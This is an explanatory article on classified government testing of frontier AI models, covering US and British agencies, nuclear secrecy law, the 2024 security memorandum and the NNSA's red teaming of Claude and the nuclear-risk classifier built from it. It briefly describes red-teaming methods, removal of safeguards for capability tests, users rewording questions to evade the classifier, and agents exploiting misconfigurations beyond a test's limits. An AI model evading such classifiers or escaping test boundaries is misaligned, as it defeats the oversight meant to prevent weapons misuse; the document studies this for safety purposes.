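# Classified government testing of frontier AI models

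## What classified testing of an AI model involves

Testing of an AI model is classified when the questions, the facilities, the results or the threshold for concern are official secrets. Since 2024, government institutes in the United States and Britain have worked with defence, intelligence, nuclear and cyber agencies to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of this testing has taken place in classified settings. The institutes mainly want to learn whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a protected network.

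In an early case that began in April 2024, the AI company Anthropic let specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) red team its model Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret computing environment. This meant questioning the model to try to get harmful help from it. The NNSA is the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works against their spread. Anthropic had used its partnership with Amazon Web Services, a cloud company, to prepare the model for government use. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed that no frontier model had run in a top secret environment before. Anthropic did not disclose what the specialists found.

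Anthropic needed the NNSA's help to test its model because it had no access to weapons secrets. Anthropic has since written that this lack of access makes nuclear risk hard for a private company to assess alone. The NNSA had the secrets but no frontier model of its own, so it needed Anthropic's.

### The agencies

The main American testing body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its documents now use "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones used "AI". Its remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation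 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. The remit lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not nuclear weapons. The centre depends on other agencies for any secret work.

These include the NNSA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and makes codes for the US government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, called the Department of War in 2026 documents. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian government networks and services such as power and water.

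Britain's testing body is the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. GCHQ is Britain's signals-intelligence agency, and its National Cyber Security Centre advises companies and the public on defending against hacking. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory does research for the Ministry of Defence, including on chemical and biological weapons.

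### Clearances, levels and authorised systems

A security clearance is an official decision, made after a background check, that a person may handle secrets up to a certain level. To see particular information, the person must also need it for their work. The levels depend on how much harm a leak would do. Under *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, nuclear information is Top Secret if officials would expect its release to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security and Secret if they would expect "serious damage". Confidential, the lowest level, covers information whose release would pose an undue risk to defence and security. Britain's levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret.

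US secrets also have a category, which identifies the legal basis for keeping them secret. Officials classify most defence and intelligence secrets under a presidential order. Nuclear-weapons secrets fall under an act of Congress and have their own markings and trained classifiers. Even a person with a high clearance must complete separate training before gaining access to these secrets.

Security officials must also examine a computer system and authorise it for secrets of a given level and category before staff may load such secrets onto it. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced the first cloud with enterprise authorisation for nuclear-weapons information at the Secret level, which it set up with Amazon Web Services to connect its laboratories, plants and sites. Axios reported the level of the environment used for the 2024 test of Claude but not its category, so it is unclear whether the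 specialists could type real weapon-design information into it.

### Restricted Data

The legal name for nuclear-weapons secrets is Restricted Data. According to DOE's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, Congress put them under special control in the Atomic Energy Act because people saw nuclear weapons as uniquely destructive and wanted extraordinary measures to slow their spread. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

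Most information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is "born secret". Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains that such data is classified from the moment it exists, even if a student works it out alone. The paper's main example is a 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive*. The writer Howard Morland had pieced together an account of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and public material. The government argued that the account was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together before, and a court blocked publication with a preliminary injunction. The government later dropped the case, so no appeals court ruled on the doctrine. Current regulations similarly allow a classifier to mark a document as Restricted Data because of how it combines facts that are each unclassified.

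The Code of Federal Regulations presumes that basic physics, most information on civilian power reactors, the general effects of nuclear weapons and general descriptions of how plants make nuclear material are unclassified. A model that explains fission to a student therefore raises no legal problem. The regulations presume that detailed weapon designs, material properties that matter mainly in a nuclear explosion, and details of the critical steps in making nuclear material are classified.

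A company that wants to test its own model on weapon design needs an answer key, but the answers to the most important questions are Restricted Data, which staff without clearance and training cannot lawfully obtain. If they try to derive the answers from textbooks and calculation, their notes may also be Restricted Data, and the regulations presume new information of that sort to be classified until the Energy Department's Director of Classification decides. They also cannot ask an insider to check the work, because people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm the accuracy of suspected secrets that they see in open literature. The same obstacles apply to marking the model's answers, since the marker has to know what is correct.

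The law is unclear in places. Criminal penalties apply only to someone who intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe the data will be used to injure it. Zhang and Henderson think that a developer who has publicly warned of nuclear risks from its models would struggle to deny having reason to believe this. The regulations also require the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to decide in writing whether privately generated information is Restricted Data, which fits awkwardly with the idea that such information is secret from the moment it is created. A company can still test its model on open nuclear physics, but it has no lawful way to find out whether a fluent answer about weapon design is right.

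### Four things that can be secret

The word "classified" can apply to the questions and answer key, the place where the model runs, the results, or the threshold at which officials become concerned. For example, an agency might test a model with twenty questions about breaking into a power company's network. It could ask harmless-looking questions over the internet and publish the score, but keep the answer key secret because it describes an unrepaired flaw. It could ask textbook questions in a classified cloud, where its analysts intend to use the model, and publish everything else. It could ask the textbook questions on ordinary computers and withhold the score so that a hostile state does not learn how useful the model would be. Or it could publish the questions and a score of 14, but not whether officials consider that score worrying.

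Classified test questions can be entered only into computers authorized to hold them, so tests that use them must also be run in a classified setting. Unpublished results are not necessarily classified, because a company may withhold them for commercial reasons.

The 2024 test of Claude took place at a secret location, and its results are undisclosed. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the NSA's director uses a secret threshold to judge whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order does not publicly define that term and that the same official sets and applies the standard. For nuclear risks, Zhang and Henderson want the government to establish clear thresholds, partly because smaller developers lack the private contacts with officials that large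 companies can rely on.

### The steps of a test

Evaluators first need access to the model, which developers give under voluntary agreements. The agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, cover models before and after release and allow testing in classified environments. In an unclassified test, evaluators can send their questions to the company's own servers. Classified questions cannot be sent there, so the model has to run on a system the government has authorised.

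The developer may then weaken or remove the model's safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from giving dangerous help. NIST reports that developers "frequently" supply such models. If a model refuses every question about enriching uranium, the evaluators cannot tell how much help it could give.

Evaluators next try to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They rephrase questions, allow many attempts, give the model more time to reason and connect it to tools. If they put little effort into this step, a low score may be due more to poor testing than to the model's limits.

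Tests of hacking ability often use agents, which combine a model with software that lets it act without step-by-step instruction. A capable agent may act outside the limits of the test. In October 2026 the NSA, CISA and the US centre at NIST published voluntary guidance on this problem, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's network access to a short list of permitted connections, to use computing infrastructure only once where possible, and to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

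Experts then grade the answers. In an exam with fixed questions, they compare each answer with a key. In red teaming, they follow up promising answers and judge whether the result would help an attacker. Answers on nuclear topics may also be secret. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, staff must protect a text that might contain Restricted Data at the highest level it could turn out to have, until a classifier with expertise in the subject has reviewed it. If no existing guide covers the content, the question goes to the Director of Classification, who has up to 90 days to answer, a long time for a company waiting to release a model.

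Evaluators need a baseline to measure a model's uplift, which is how much it improves a person's chance of causing harm compared with the tools that person already has. If 3 of 20 novices complete a task with a search engine and 7 of another 20 complete it with the model's help, success rises from 15% to 35%, an uplift of 20 percentage points. With groups this small, chance alone could easily produce that gap. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that human baselines in AI evaluations need to be more rigorous and transparent before comparisons between people and models mean much. Secrecy adds another difficulty, because everyone who sees classified material needs a clearance, and a cleared weapons scientist is a poor stand-in for a novice. Official US guidance on measuring uplift is still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*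 (2026) announced the centre's first public draft on 24 November, and the draft is open for comment until February 2027.

Finally, the evaluators report to the developer, whose engineers may have no clearances. The agency has to write its findings at a level the engineers are allowed to read, or move the secret parts into a classified addendum. After a year of red teaming Claude, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation concerns weapons development, written at a classification level it could share with the company. A developer can learn from such a list what to block without learning why a particular answer would be dangerous.

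### Capability and safeguards

Testing a model without safeguards measures its capability, or what it could do for a user who got past every protection. Testing it with safeguards on measures how well they work. Anthropic turned the NNSA's list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and benign, and tried it on several hundred artificial prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones. That figure doesn't measure Claude's knowledge of weapon design, because the classifier would have caught the same prompts if it were protecting a far less capable model.

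Safeguard test results go out of date sooner than capability results, because a developer can repair a weak filter after release and an attacker can find a new way around a strong one. Capability results may also need revision if better elicitation later brings out abilities that the first evaluators missed.

Capability matters more for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if someone could retrieve nuclear secrets from such a model, the parameters themselves might be Restricted Data. A developer who discovered this after release could not recall the downloaded copies.

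## The US memorandum that divided the testing, and the TRAINS Taskforce, 2024

On 24 October 2024 President Joe Biden issued a memorandum that divided the testing of frontier models among US agencies. He had ordered its drafting a year earlier in Executive Order 14110. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, covers testing in section 3.3 and also addresses immigration, chip supply and the government's own use of AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Donald Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026 and replaced it with NSPM-11.

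Biden attached a classified annex to NSM-25 that covers further national security issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), held the day before publication, an unnamed senior official told reporters that the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats". Neither description mentions testing, so it is unclear whether the annex adds to the public instructions.

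### Tasks and deadlines

Companies could refuse any of the tests, but the agencies had deadlines. The White House set these in days from the memorandum's date, and the table converts them to calendar dates.

| Body | Task | Setting | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | Develop rapid tests of models' ability to help with hacking | Classified | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA | Develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks | Classified and unclassified | 21 February 2025 |
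| US AI Safety Institute | Test at least two frontier models before release | Unclassified | 22 April 2025 |
| Energy Department | Complete first nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model | Classified and unclassified | 22 April 2025 |
| Energy Department, Department of Homeland Security and US AI Safety Institute | Write a roadmap for chemical and biological evaluations | Classified | 22 May 2025 |
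| Energy Department | Set up a pilot project with facilities for chemical and biological tests | Classified | 21 July 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute and Energy Department | Report separately to the president on their tests | Not specified | 21 July 2025, then yearly |

The institute had to test whether a model could help with hacking attacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the building of other models with the same dangerous abilities. The deadline was "subject to private sector cooperation", so the institute would not have broken its instructions if every company had refused. But FedScoop reported that it already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their models before and after release.

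The institute also had to write guidance for developers on measuring these abilities, preventing misuse and checking that safeguards work. It had to recommend tests of general skills such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, too. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, welcomed this wider remit. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), he pointed out that models of the time had trouble staying on course during long tasks. If developers solved that problem, he argued, models could become much more useful for both hacking and weapons research.

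The NSA's AI Security Center had to develop classified tests of whether a model could detect, generate or worsen cyber threats, and of how far a misused model could speed up an attack. Biden set a deadline for the NSA to be able to run these tests, but no deadline for testing an actual model. Section 3.3 required the institute and the Energy Department to report to the president on their tests, but did not require this of the NSA.

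Biden gave the Energy Department much more detailed instructions. It was to try to build and maintain facilities that could run both classified and unclassified tests, using Restricted Data and secret information about threats. The plans included regularly updated automated tests and an interface for human red teamers. The department also had to work out the technical and legal arrangements for moving models into these facilities quickly and securely. Without these, each test could have required a new negotiation over how to protect the company's model and the government's secrets.

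The department's specialists had 30 days to complete their first evaluation once the NNSA had a model at the right classification level. They had to test it largely as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on specialised material). Withers noted that governments hold much of the high-quality data that could improve a model in fields such as weapons design. Testing only the original model could therefore understate what a hostile state might do with it after fine-tuning.

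In its yearly report the department had to recommend any corrective action, including steps to stop the unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data. It also had to judge whether its own testing methods were adequate.

Plans for chemical and biological testing were less advanced. Biden called for classified evaluations but gave no agency a date for running one. The three bodies writing the roadmap had to consider which evaluations to run first, how to protect sensitive information, how to keep the work going, and how to prevent others from mistaking an evaluation for weapons development. The Department of Homeland Security would supply information about threats and help interpret results.

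The Energy Department described its part in this work more broadly than the memorandum did. *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) says the department would "coordinate across the U.S. government" on assessments of chemical, biological and other threats. Under the memorandum, it shared the roadmap with Homeland Security and the institute.

### Why a civilian institute dealt with the companies

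Biden acknowledged in the memorandum that most recent advances in AI had occurred outside government and that the private sector held much of the computing power and expertise. He made the institute the companies' main point of contact for testing. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), he did so because Americans need to know when they can trust AI systems and the institute's technical experts understand the technology. The fact sheet does not explain why the NSA or the Energy Department would have been a worse choice.

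The arrangement let a company deal with a single office. If any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute was to be the main channel for passing the finding and any recommended fixes to the developer. Every agency that conducted or funded safety tests therefore had to share its results with the institute within 30 days of finishing the tests.

If a company had given the NNSA a copy of a model on 1 March, specialists would have had until 31 March to complete the first evaluation, and the Energy Department until 30 April to send the results to the institute. The institute would then have told the company about any serious danger. Section 3.3 did not require the company to delay the model's release while it waited.

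The 30-day rule was subject to the usual protections for classified information. Institute staff without the right clearance could not have read a full report on nuclear weapon design, so the institute might have had to pass on a warning without seeing all the evidence behind it. The memorandum set no matching deadline for the institute, which had to share its own results with other agencies only "as appropriate".

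Supporters of leaving some tests to agencies that do classified work pointed to what those agencies knew. Withers argued in the CNAS commentary that classified evaluations were necessary to understand the full risk from models in the hands of US adversaries. He thought unclassified tests had obvious limits for risks such as the spread of nuclear weapons. Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, similarly argued that her department was unique among federal agencies in how it combined scientific and national security work.

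Nuclear risk was the only field in which Biden excluded the institute from leading even the unclassified tests. For hacking, the institute would lead the unclassified tests and the NSA would add classified ones. For example, the institute could give a model a textbook hacking exercise, while the NSA could test it against the agency's own secret methods.

This division of testing covered only the dangers of misuse and malfunction. An agency that wanted to use a model for national security work had to judge for itself whether the model was suitable, and the institute had no responsibility for that decision.

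### Risks without a secret agency behind them

The institute alone had to test for system autonomy, a model's ability to act without human direction. No defence, intelligence or energy agency was assigned classified tests in this field. The memorandum gives no reason for this. A likely reason is that the NSA had long experience of hacking and the NNSA of nuclear weapons, while no agency was known to have comparable classified knowledge of how AI models behave when they act alone.

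The institute's unclassified tests also had to address, "as appropriate", risks to human rights and civil liberties, including those related to privacy, discrimination, freedom of expression and the safety of individuals and groups. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS objected that the United States had no comprehensive federal privacy law and urged Congress to pass one. He thought voluntary tests of privacy risks would work better if they could build on such a law.

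The memorandum named no tester for some dangers. Section 3.3 does not mention help with conventional weapons. CISA had to keep applying the institute's guidance to critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, but had no instruction to test models itself. Biden warned at the start of the memorandum that misuse of AI could strengthen authoritarian governments and undermine democratic institutions. He asked the institute for guidance on harassment and impersonation, but assigned no specific test of whether a model could help a government or party manipulate voters. The institute could have added tests in any of these fields, because its remit included "other risks as appropriate".

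The memorandum required several agencies, including the Defense Department and the NSA, to prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness. That research might eventually have improved tests of autonomy, but this instruction did not require the agencies to examine any particular model before its release.

### Criticism of the memorandum

On the White House call before the memorandum was public, a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to make companies' voluntary commitments binding so that they did not depend on the whims of chief executives. An official replied that discussions with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum focused on the government's commitments about its own use of AI. The official's reply did not address what would happen if a company refused. Section 3.3 gave the institute and the NSA no power to demand a model before its release. Agencies could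 test an open-weight model without its developer's help, but only once it was publicly available to download.

Patrick Tucker, a reporter for the news site Defense One, cited a new paper by Meredith Whittaker and others at the AI Now Institute, a research group, about the dangers of using commercial AI products for national security. Tucker said these products often produce made-up facts or false alarms, and that their training data may include personal information about Americans. Officials replied that agencies already had to accredit their systems and were starting with pilots and experiments, and that lawyers were reviewing new problems. One official added that the memorandum required classified testing "for this very reason".

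That last point addressed only part of Tucker's concern. The tests in section 3.3 mainly measure whether a model could help an attacker. A model that gives no useful help with a nuclear weapon may still invent a fact in an intelligence summary. The agencies that planned to use the model were mostly responsible for finding such errors.

Others doubted whether the agencies could carry out the plan. In Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024), people familiar with the subject attributed the short deadlines to the pace of technological change. Vivek Chilukuri, director of the technology programme at CNAS, warned that agencies often resist reform and that success would take years of pressure from the top. He also noted that any deadline after 20 January 2025 would depend on the next administration. Every testing deadline in section 3.3 fell after that date, the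 earliest by about a month.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, predicted in *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* that Kamala Harris would continue most of Biden's AI policies if she won the November election. CSIS thought Donald Trump might depart from them sharply, since his party had promised to repeal the executive order behind the memorandum. But it thought he might cancel only some provisions, because others matched positions he had taken.

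The memorandum also encouraged agencies to adopt AI faster. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, argued that testing would support this. CSIS reported that he thought agencies would be slower to experiment with a system if they lacked confidence in its safety.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

On 20 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election, the institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, through which the agencies could test models together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes it as a way to put the memorandum's approach into practice, although section 3.3 does not mention a taskforce. The announcement came as the United States prepared to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco.

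The institute chaired the taskforce. Its founding members were:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the military's use of AI
- the Energy Department and ten of its 17 national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, which is part of the Department of Health and Human Services.

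The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), its version of the same announcement, lists the laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the country's nuclear weapons, and Sandia engineers many of their non-nuclear parts. The group therefore included laboratories with the secret knowledge that companies lack, as well as others better known for open science.

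NIST listed the taskforce's fields as nuclear and radiological risks, biological and chemical risks, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, ending the list with "and more". Critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities went beyond the tests in section 3.3. NIST did not explain what it meant by conventional military capabilities, which could cover, for example, whether a model can help someone design a missile guidance system. System autonomy, which Biden had assigned to the institute, was not on the list, though "and more" could include it.

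Each member would contribute its expertise, technical facilities and other resources. Together they would develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), assess national security risks and hold red-teaming exercises.

One member, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state, sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led its work on generative AI (PNNL, 2024). A month after the launch, Baweja expected the taskforce to give safety experts a chance to evaluate models before release and to work out whether people could use them for harm. Hodas hoped its findings would show which safeguards new models needed.

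The taskforce's future looked uncertain. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported doubts about whether the institute would survive, since Trump aimed to repeal the executive order under which Biden had created it. The institute survived, was renamed CAISI in June 2025, and kept the taskforce.

### What is known of the taskforce's work

In May 2026, NIST updated its original announcement to report that TRAINS had continued to expand and included participants from "more than 10 agencies". It did not name the new ones. The taskforce began with five departments, including Commerce, so it had at least doubled if NIST was counting only departments. But the founding announcement also named the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health and the Pentagon's AI office. If NIST counted such bodies separately, the taskforce may have added only a few agencies.

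The clearest official account of how members work together also dates from May 2026, when NIST announced new testing agreements with companies. NIST wrote that evaluators from across government "may participate" in the centre's evaluations and regularly give feedback through TRAINS. The taskforce was therefore still active about 18 months after its founding. NIST did not disclose how often other agencies took part in the centre's tests, or whether the centre's staff took part in classified tests at the NSA or the national laboratories.

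Neither of NIST's May 2026 statements names a model that the taskforce had tested as a group, a benchmark it had built or a risk assessment it had completed. Section 3.3 did not require agencies to publish test results, and the yearly reports it called for went to the president. The lack of published findings is therefore weak evidence that the taskforce did little.

It is also hard to tell which of the members' known tests were part of the taskforce's work. The NNSA, for example, began red teaming Claude in a top secret environment in April 2024, seven months before TRAINS was formed. It may have continued that work with Anthropic outside the taskforce.

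## Nuclear and radiological testing, 2024 to 2026

The NNSA's work with Anthropic is the best-documented example of a US agency testing a frontier model in a classified setting. Anthropic dates the formal partnership to February 2024 in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 report on that model's abilities and risks. The NNSA began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June. Axios reported in November 2024 that this pilot programme would run until February 2025. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was still working with the NNSA on evaluations, though it did not name the later models.

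Anthropic relies heavily on these tests because it runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own. It publishes no results for nuclear risks, whereas the Opus 4.6 system card lists about ten evaluations for biological risks and gives scores for most of them. Anthropic's own staff receive only "high-level metrics and guidance" from the NNSA. They might learn that a new model did better than the last one, but not which questions it got right.

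In the same system card, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not reach the company's next threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The evidence it gave came from biology. Anthropic also admitted that it had a limited understanding of who might misuse the model and what abilities they would need, partly because its access to information was restricted. A reader cannot tell whether, or how much, the NNSA's findings influenced the decision to release the model.

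### Why the tests ran on government systems

An ordinary user's questions to Claude go to commercial servers, and the company may keep a record of them. The NNSA could not have tested the model properly that way, because the specialists' questions about weapon design and Claude's answers might both have contained Restricted Data.

Even harmless-looking questions could have revealed secrets. If a specialist asked about ten stages of building a weapon, accepted nine answers and pressed Claude repeatedly on the tenth, anyone who read the record could guess that the tenth stage was the hard one, or that Claude had come close to the truth. Inside a top secret cloud, the specialist could follow up freely, but the record stayed there too, so Anthropic's engineers could not read it to find out what their model had done wrong.

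It is still unclear how sensitive the questions were. The cloud that the NNSA launched in June 2026 was the first with enterprise authorisation for Restricted Data, so the 2024 environment either had no authorisation to hold such data or had a narrower authorisation, perhaps for a single project. If it had no authorisation, the specialists would have had to test Claude without entering real weapon secrets and rely on their own knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer.

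### From secret findings to a public safeguard

NNSA staff red teamed Anthropic's Claude models for about a year before the agency and the company began work on a safeguard. The NNSA then used its findings to write a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about weapons development from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's public account does not include the list. A hypothetical indicator would be a user who asks how enrichment works and then how to hide a plant from inspectors.

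Because the NNSA had kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, the company's Policy and Safeguards teams could turn it into a real-time classifier. Anthropic compares the classifier to an email spam filter.

Testing the classifier on real conversations was difficult because Anthropic had to protect its users' data and the NNSA could not share secret material. Anthropic wrote that working around these limits was harder than the technical work. To test the classifier, it took example prompts from the NNSA and generated many more artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.

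Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier in response to the NNSA's comments and repeated the cycle. Because the NNSA supplied the indicators and example prompts and also marked the results, good results show only that the classifier learned the NNSA's idea of a dangerous conversation. The indicators may not cover everything a real weapons programme would ask about, and Anthropic's engineers have no way to judge whether they do.

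Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025 and was already using it on part of Claude's traffic. Real conversations were messier than the artificial ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic caught these errors with a second step, called hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together for more context.

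Anthropic also reported that the classifier flagged deliberately worrying questions that some Anthropic red teamers sent to Claude without knowing the classifier was running. This unplanned test was fairer than the one with artificial prompts because the red teamers had not written their questions with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic did not report how many questions they sent or how many the classifier missed.

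The company planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. It is not publicly known whether any has.

### How much the error rates prove

In the test with artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* initially described the errors as benign prompts flagged as harmful, but was later corrected to say they were harmful prompts that the classifier missed.

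Anthropic took the absence of false positives as a sign that the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions". The test was too small to support this. Anthropic did not give the number of benign prompts, but its percentages allow an estimate. The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and these misses made up 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and 80 benign.

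The classifier could make no mistakes on 80 benign prompts and still have a fairly high false-positive rate. If it wrongly flagged a proportion *p* of benign conversations, the chance of no mistakes in *n* of them would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 80 prompts, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3/80, or 3.75%, at 95% confidence.

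The effect of a 3.75% rate depends on how common dangerous conversations are, and nobody has published that frequency for Claude. The table covers 10 million hypothetical conversations and assumes, for illustration, that one in 100,000 is dangerous. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous conversations.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Innocent conversations flagged | Dangerous conversations flagged | Share of flags that are innocent |
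|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75%, the highest rate compatible with the test | about 375,000 | about 95 | 99.97% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | about 95 | 99% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | about 95 | 51% |

At the highest rate, a reviewer would have to read almost 4,000 flagged conversations to find a dangerous one. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in every 100,000 benign conversations. By the rule of three, showing that it was this accurate would take about 300,000 benign test prompts without a false flag.

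The first row is probably too pessimistic. The benign test prompts were meant to resemble weapons questions, while most of Claude's users ask about things like recipes or computer code, which a nuclear classifier is unlikely to flag. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 touches on nuclear matters and that the classifier makes mistakes only among those. The 10 million conversations would then include 10,000 nuclear ones, 9,900 of them innocent. With a false-positive rate of 3.75%, the classifier would flag about 370 innocent conversations along with the 95 dangerous ones, so about four flags in five would still be wrong.

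A tool with that record could still be useful if a flag leads to a closer look rather than an automatic ban, and Anthropic's second review step provides that closer look. But the public figures cover only the first step. Anthropic has not published the proportion of flagged conversations that turned out to be harmful in real use, which would be more informative than the laboratory score.

The detection rate is also uncertain because the test used about 220 harmful prompts. The true rate for prompts of the same kind could plausibly be between 91% and 97%. A determined user who rewords a question after each refusal might evade detection better than any of the artificial prompts.

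### The dispute over whether chatbots add nuclear risk

Some specialists doubt that there was much risk to guard against. Matthew Gault's WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (2025) reported their criticism. One of them was Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety. According to the AI Now Institute's summary of the article, she considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier is pointless.

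Her argument also casts doubt on the red teaming. A model that knows nothing about a subject will pass any test for dangerous knowledge of it, even a badly designed one. If the NNSA found little to worry about in Claude 3 Sonnet, its questions may have been thorough and the model safe, or the model may just have been ignorant of the subject.

A related objection is that the basic science of nuclear weapons is decades old and widely available. Zhang and Henderson recall John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. If a student could do that with a library, a chatbot that explains the same physics might add little. But the government classified Phillips's work and made it illegal to distribute, which suggests that officials saw a danger in combining public facts well, something language models do easily.

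Critics also have reason to object that nobody outside the partnership can check its results. The NNSA's findings are secret, and although Anthropic offered its resources to other AI companies, it did not include the test prompts in its public account. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the work, because experience of running Claude in a top secret cloud could help it sell to government agencies regardless of what the red teamers found. Axios noted in 2024 that AI companies were racing for government contracts, and that a week earlier Anthropic had launched a partnership with Amazon and the software company Palantir to supply Claude to US intelligence agencies.

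The NNSA and Anthropic had defended the work before WIRED's article appeared. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios there was "a national security imperative" to test whether AI could produce outputs that posed nuclear or radiological risks. She called AI a game-changing technology and said her agency's expertise was uniquely suited to the task. Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's national security policy, said the work would help developers build stronger safeguards. Anthropic later argued that companies need to watch for nuclear risks as models become more capable, because the physics behind power reactors can also be used to develop weapons.

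None of these statements directly answers Khlaaf's point about training data. One better reply is that a model may be able to work out things that its training data did not contain. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, a 2025 paper that models how AI could change the risk of nuclear weapons spreading, gives this possibility some weight, citing research in which large models produced new proofs, reaction mechanisms and algorithmic shortcuts. If models can produce original science, limits on their training data will matter less. This reply is much stronger for recent models than it was for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

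The classifier also looks at what users are trying to do, whether or not Claude can help them. Someone who spends a week asking how to build a weapon has revealed an intention even if every answer is useless, and a company could reasonably want to know about that person. This is a reason to monitor users, but it isn't evidence that the model itself is dangerous.

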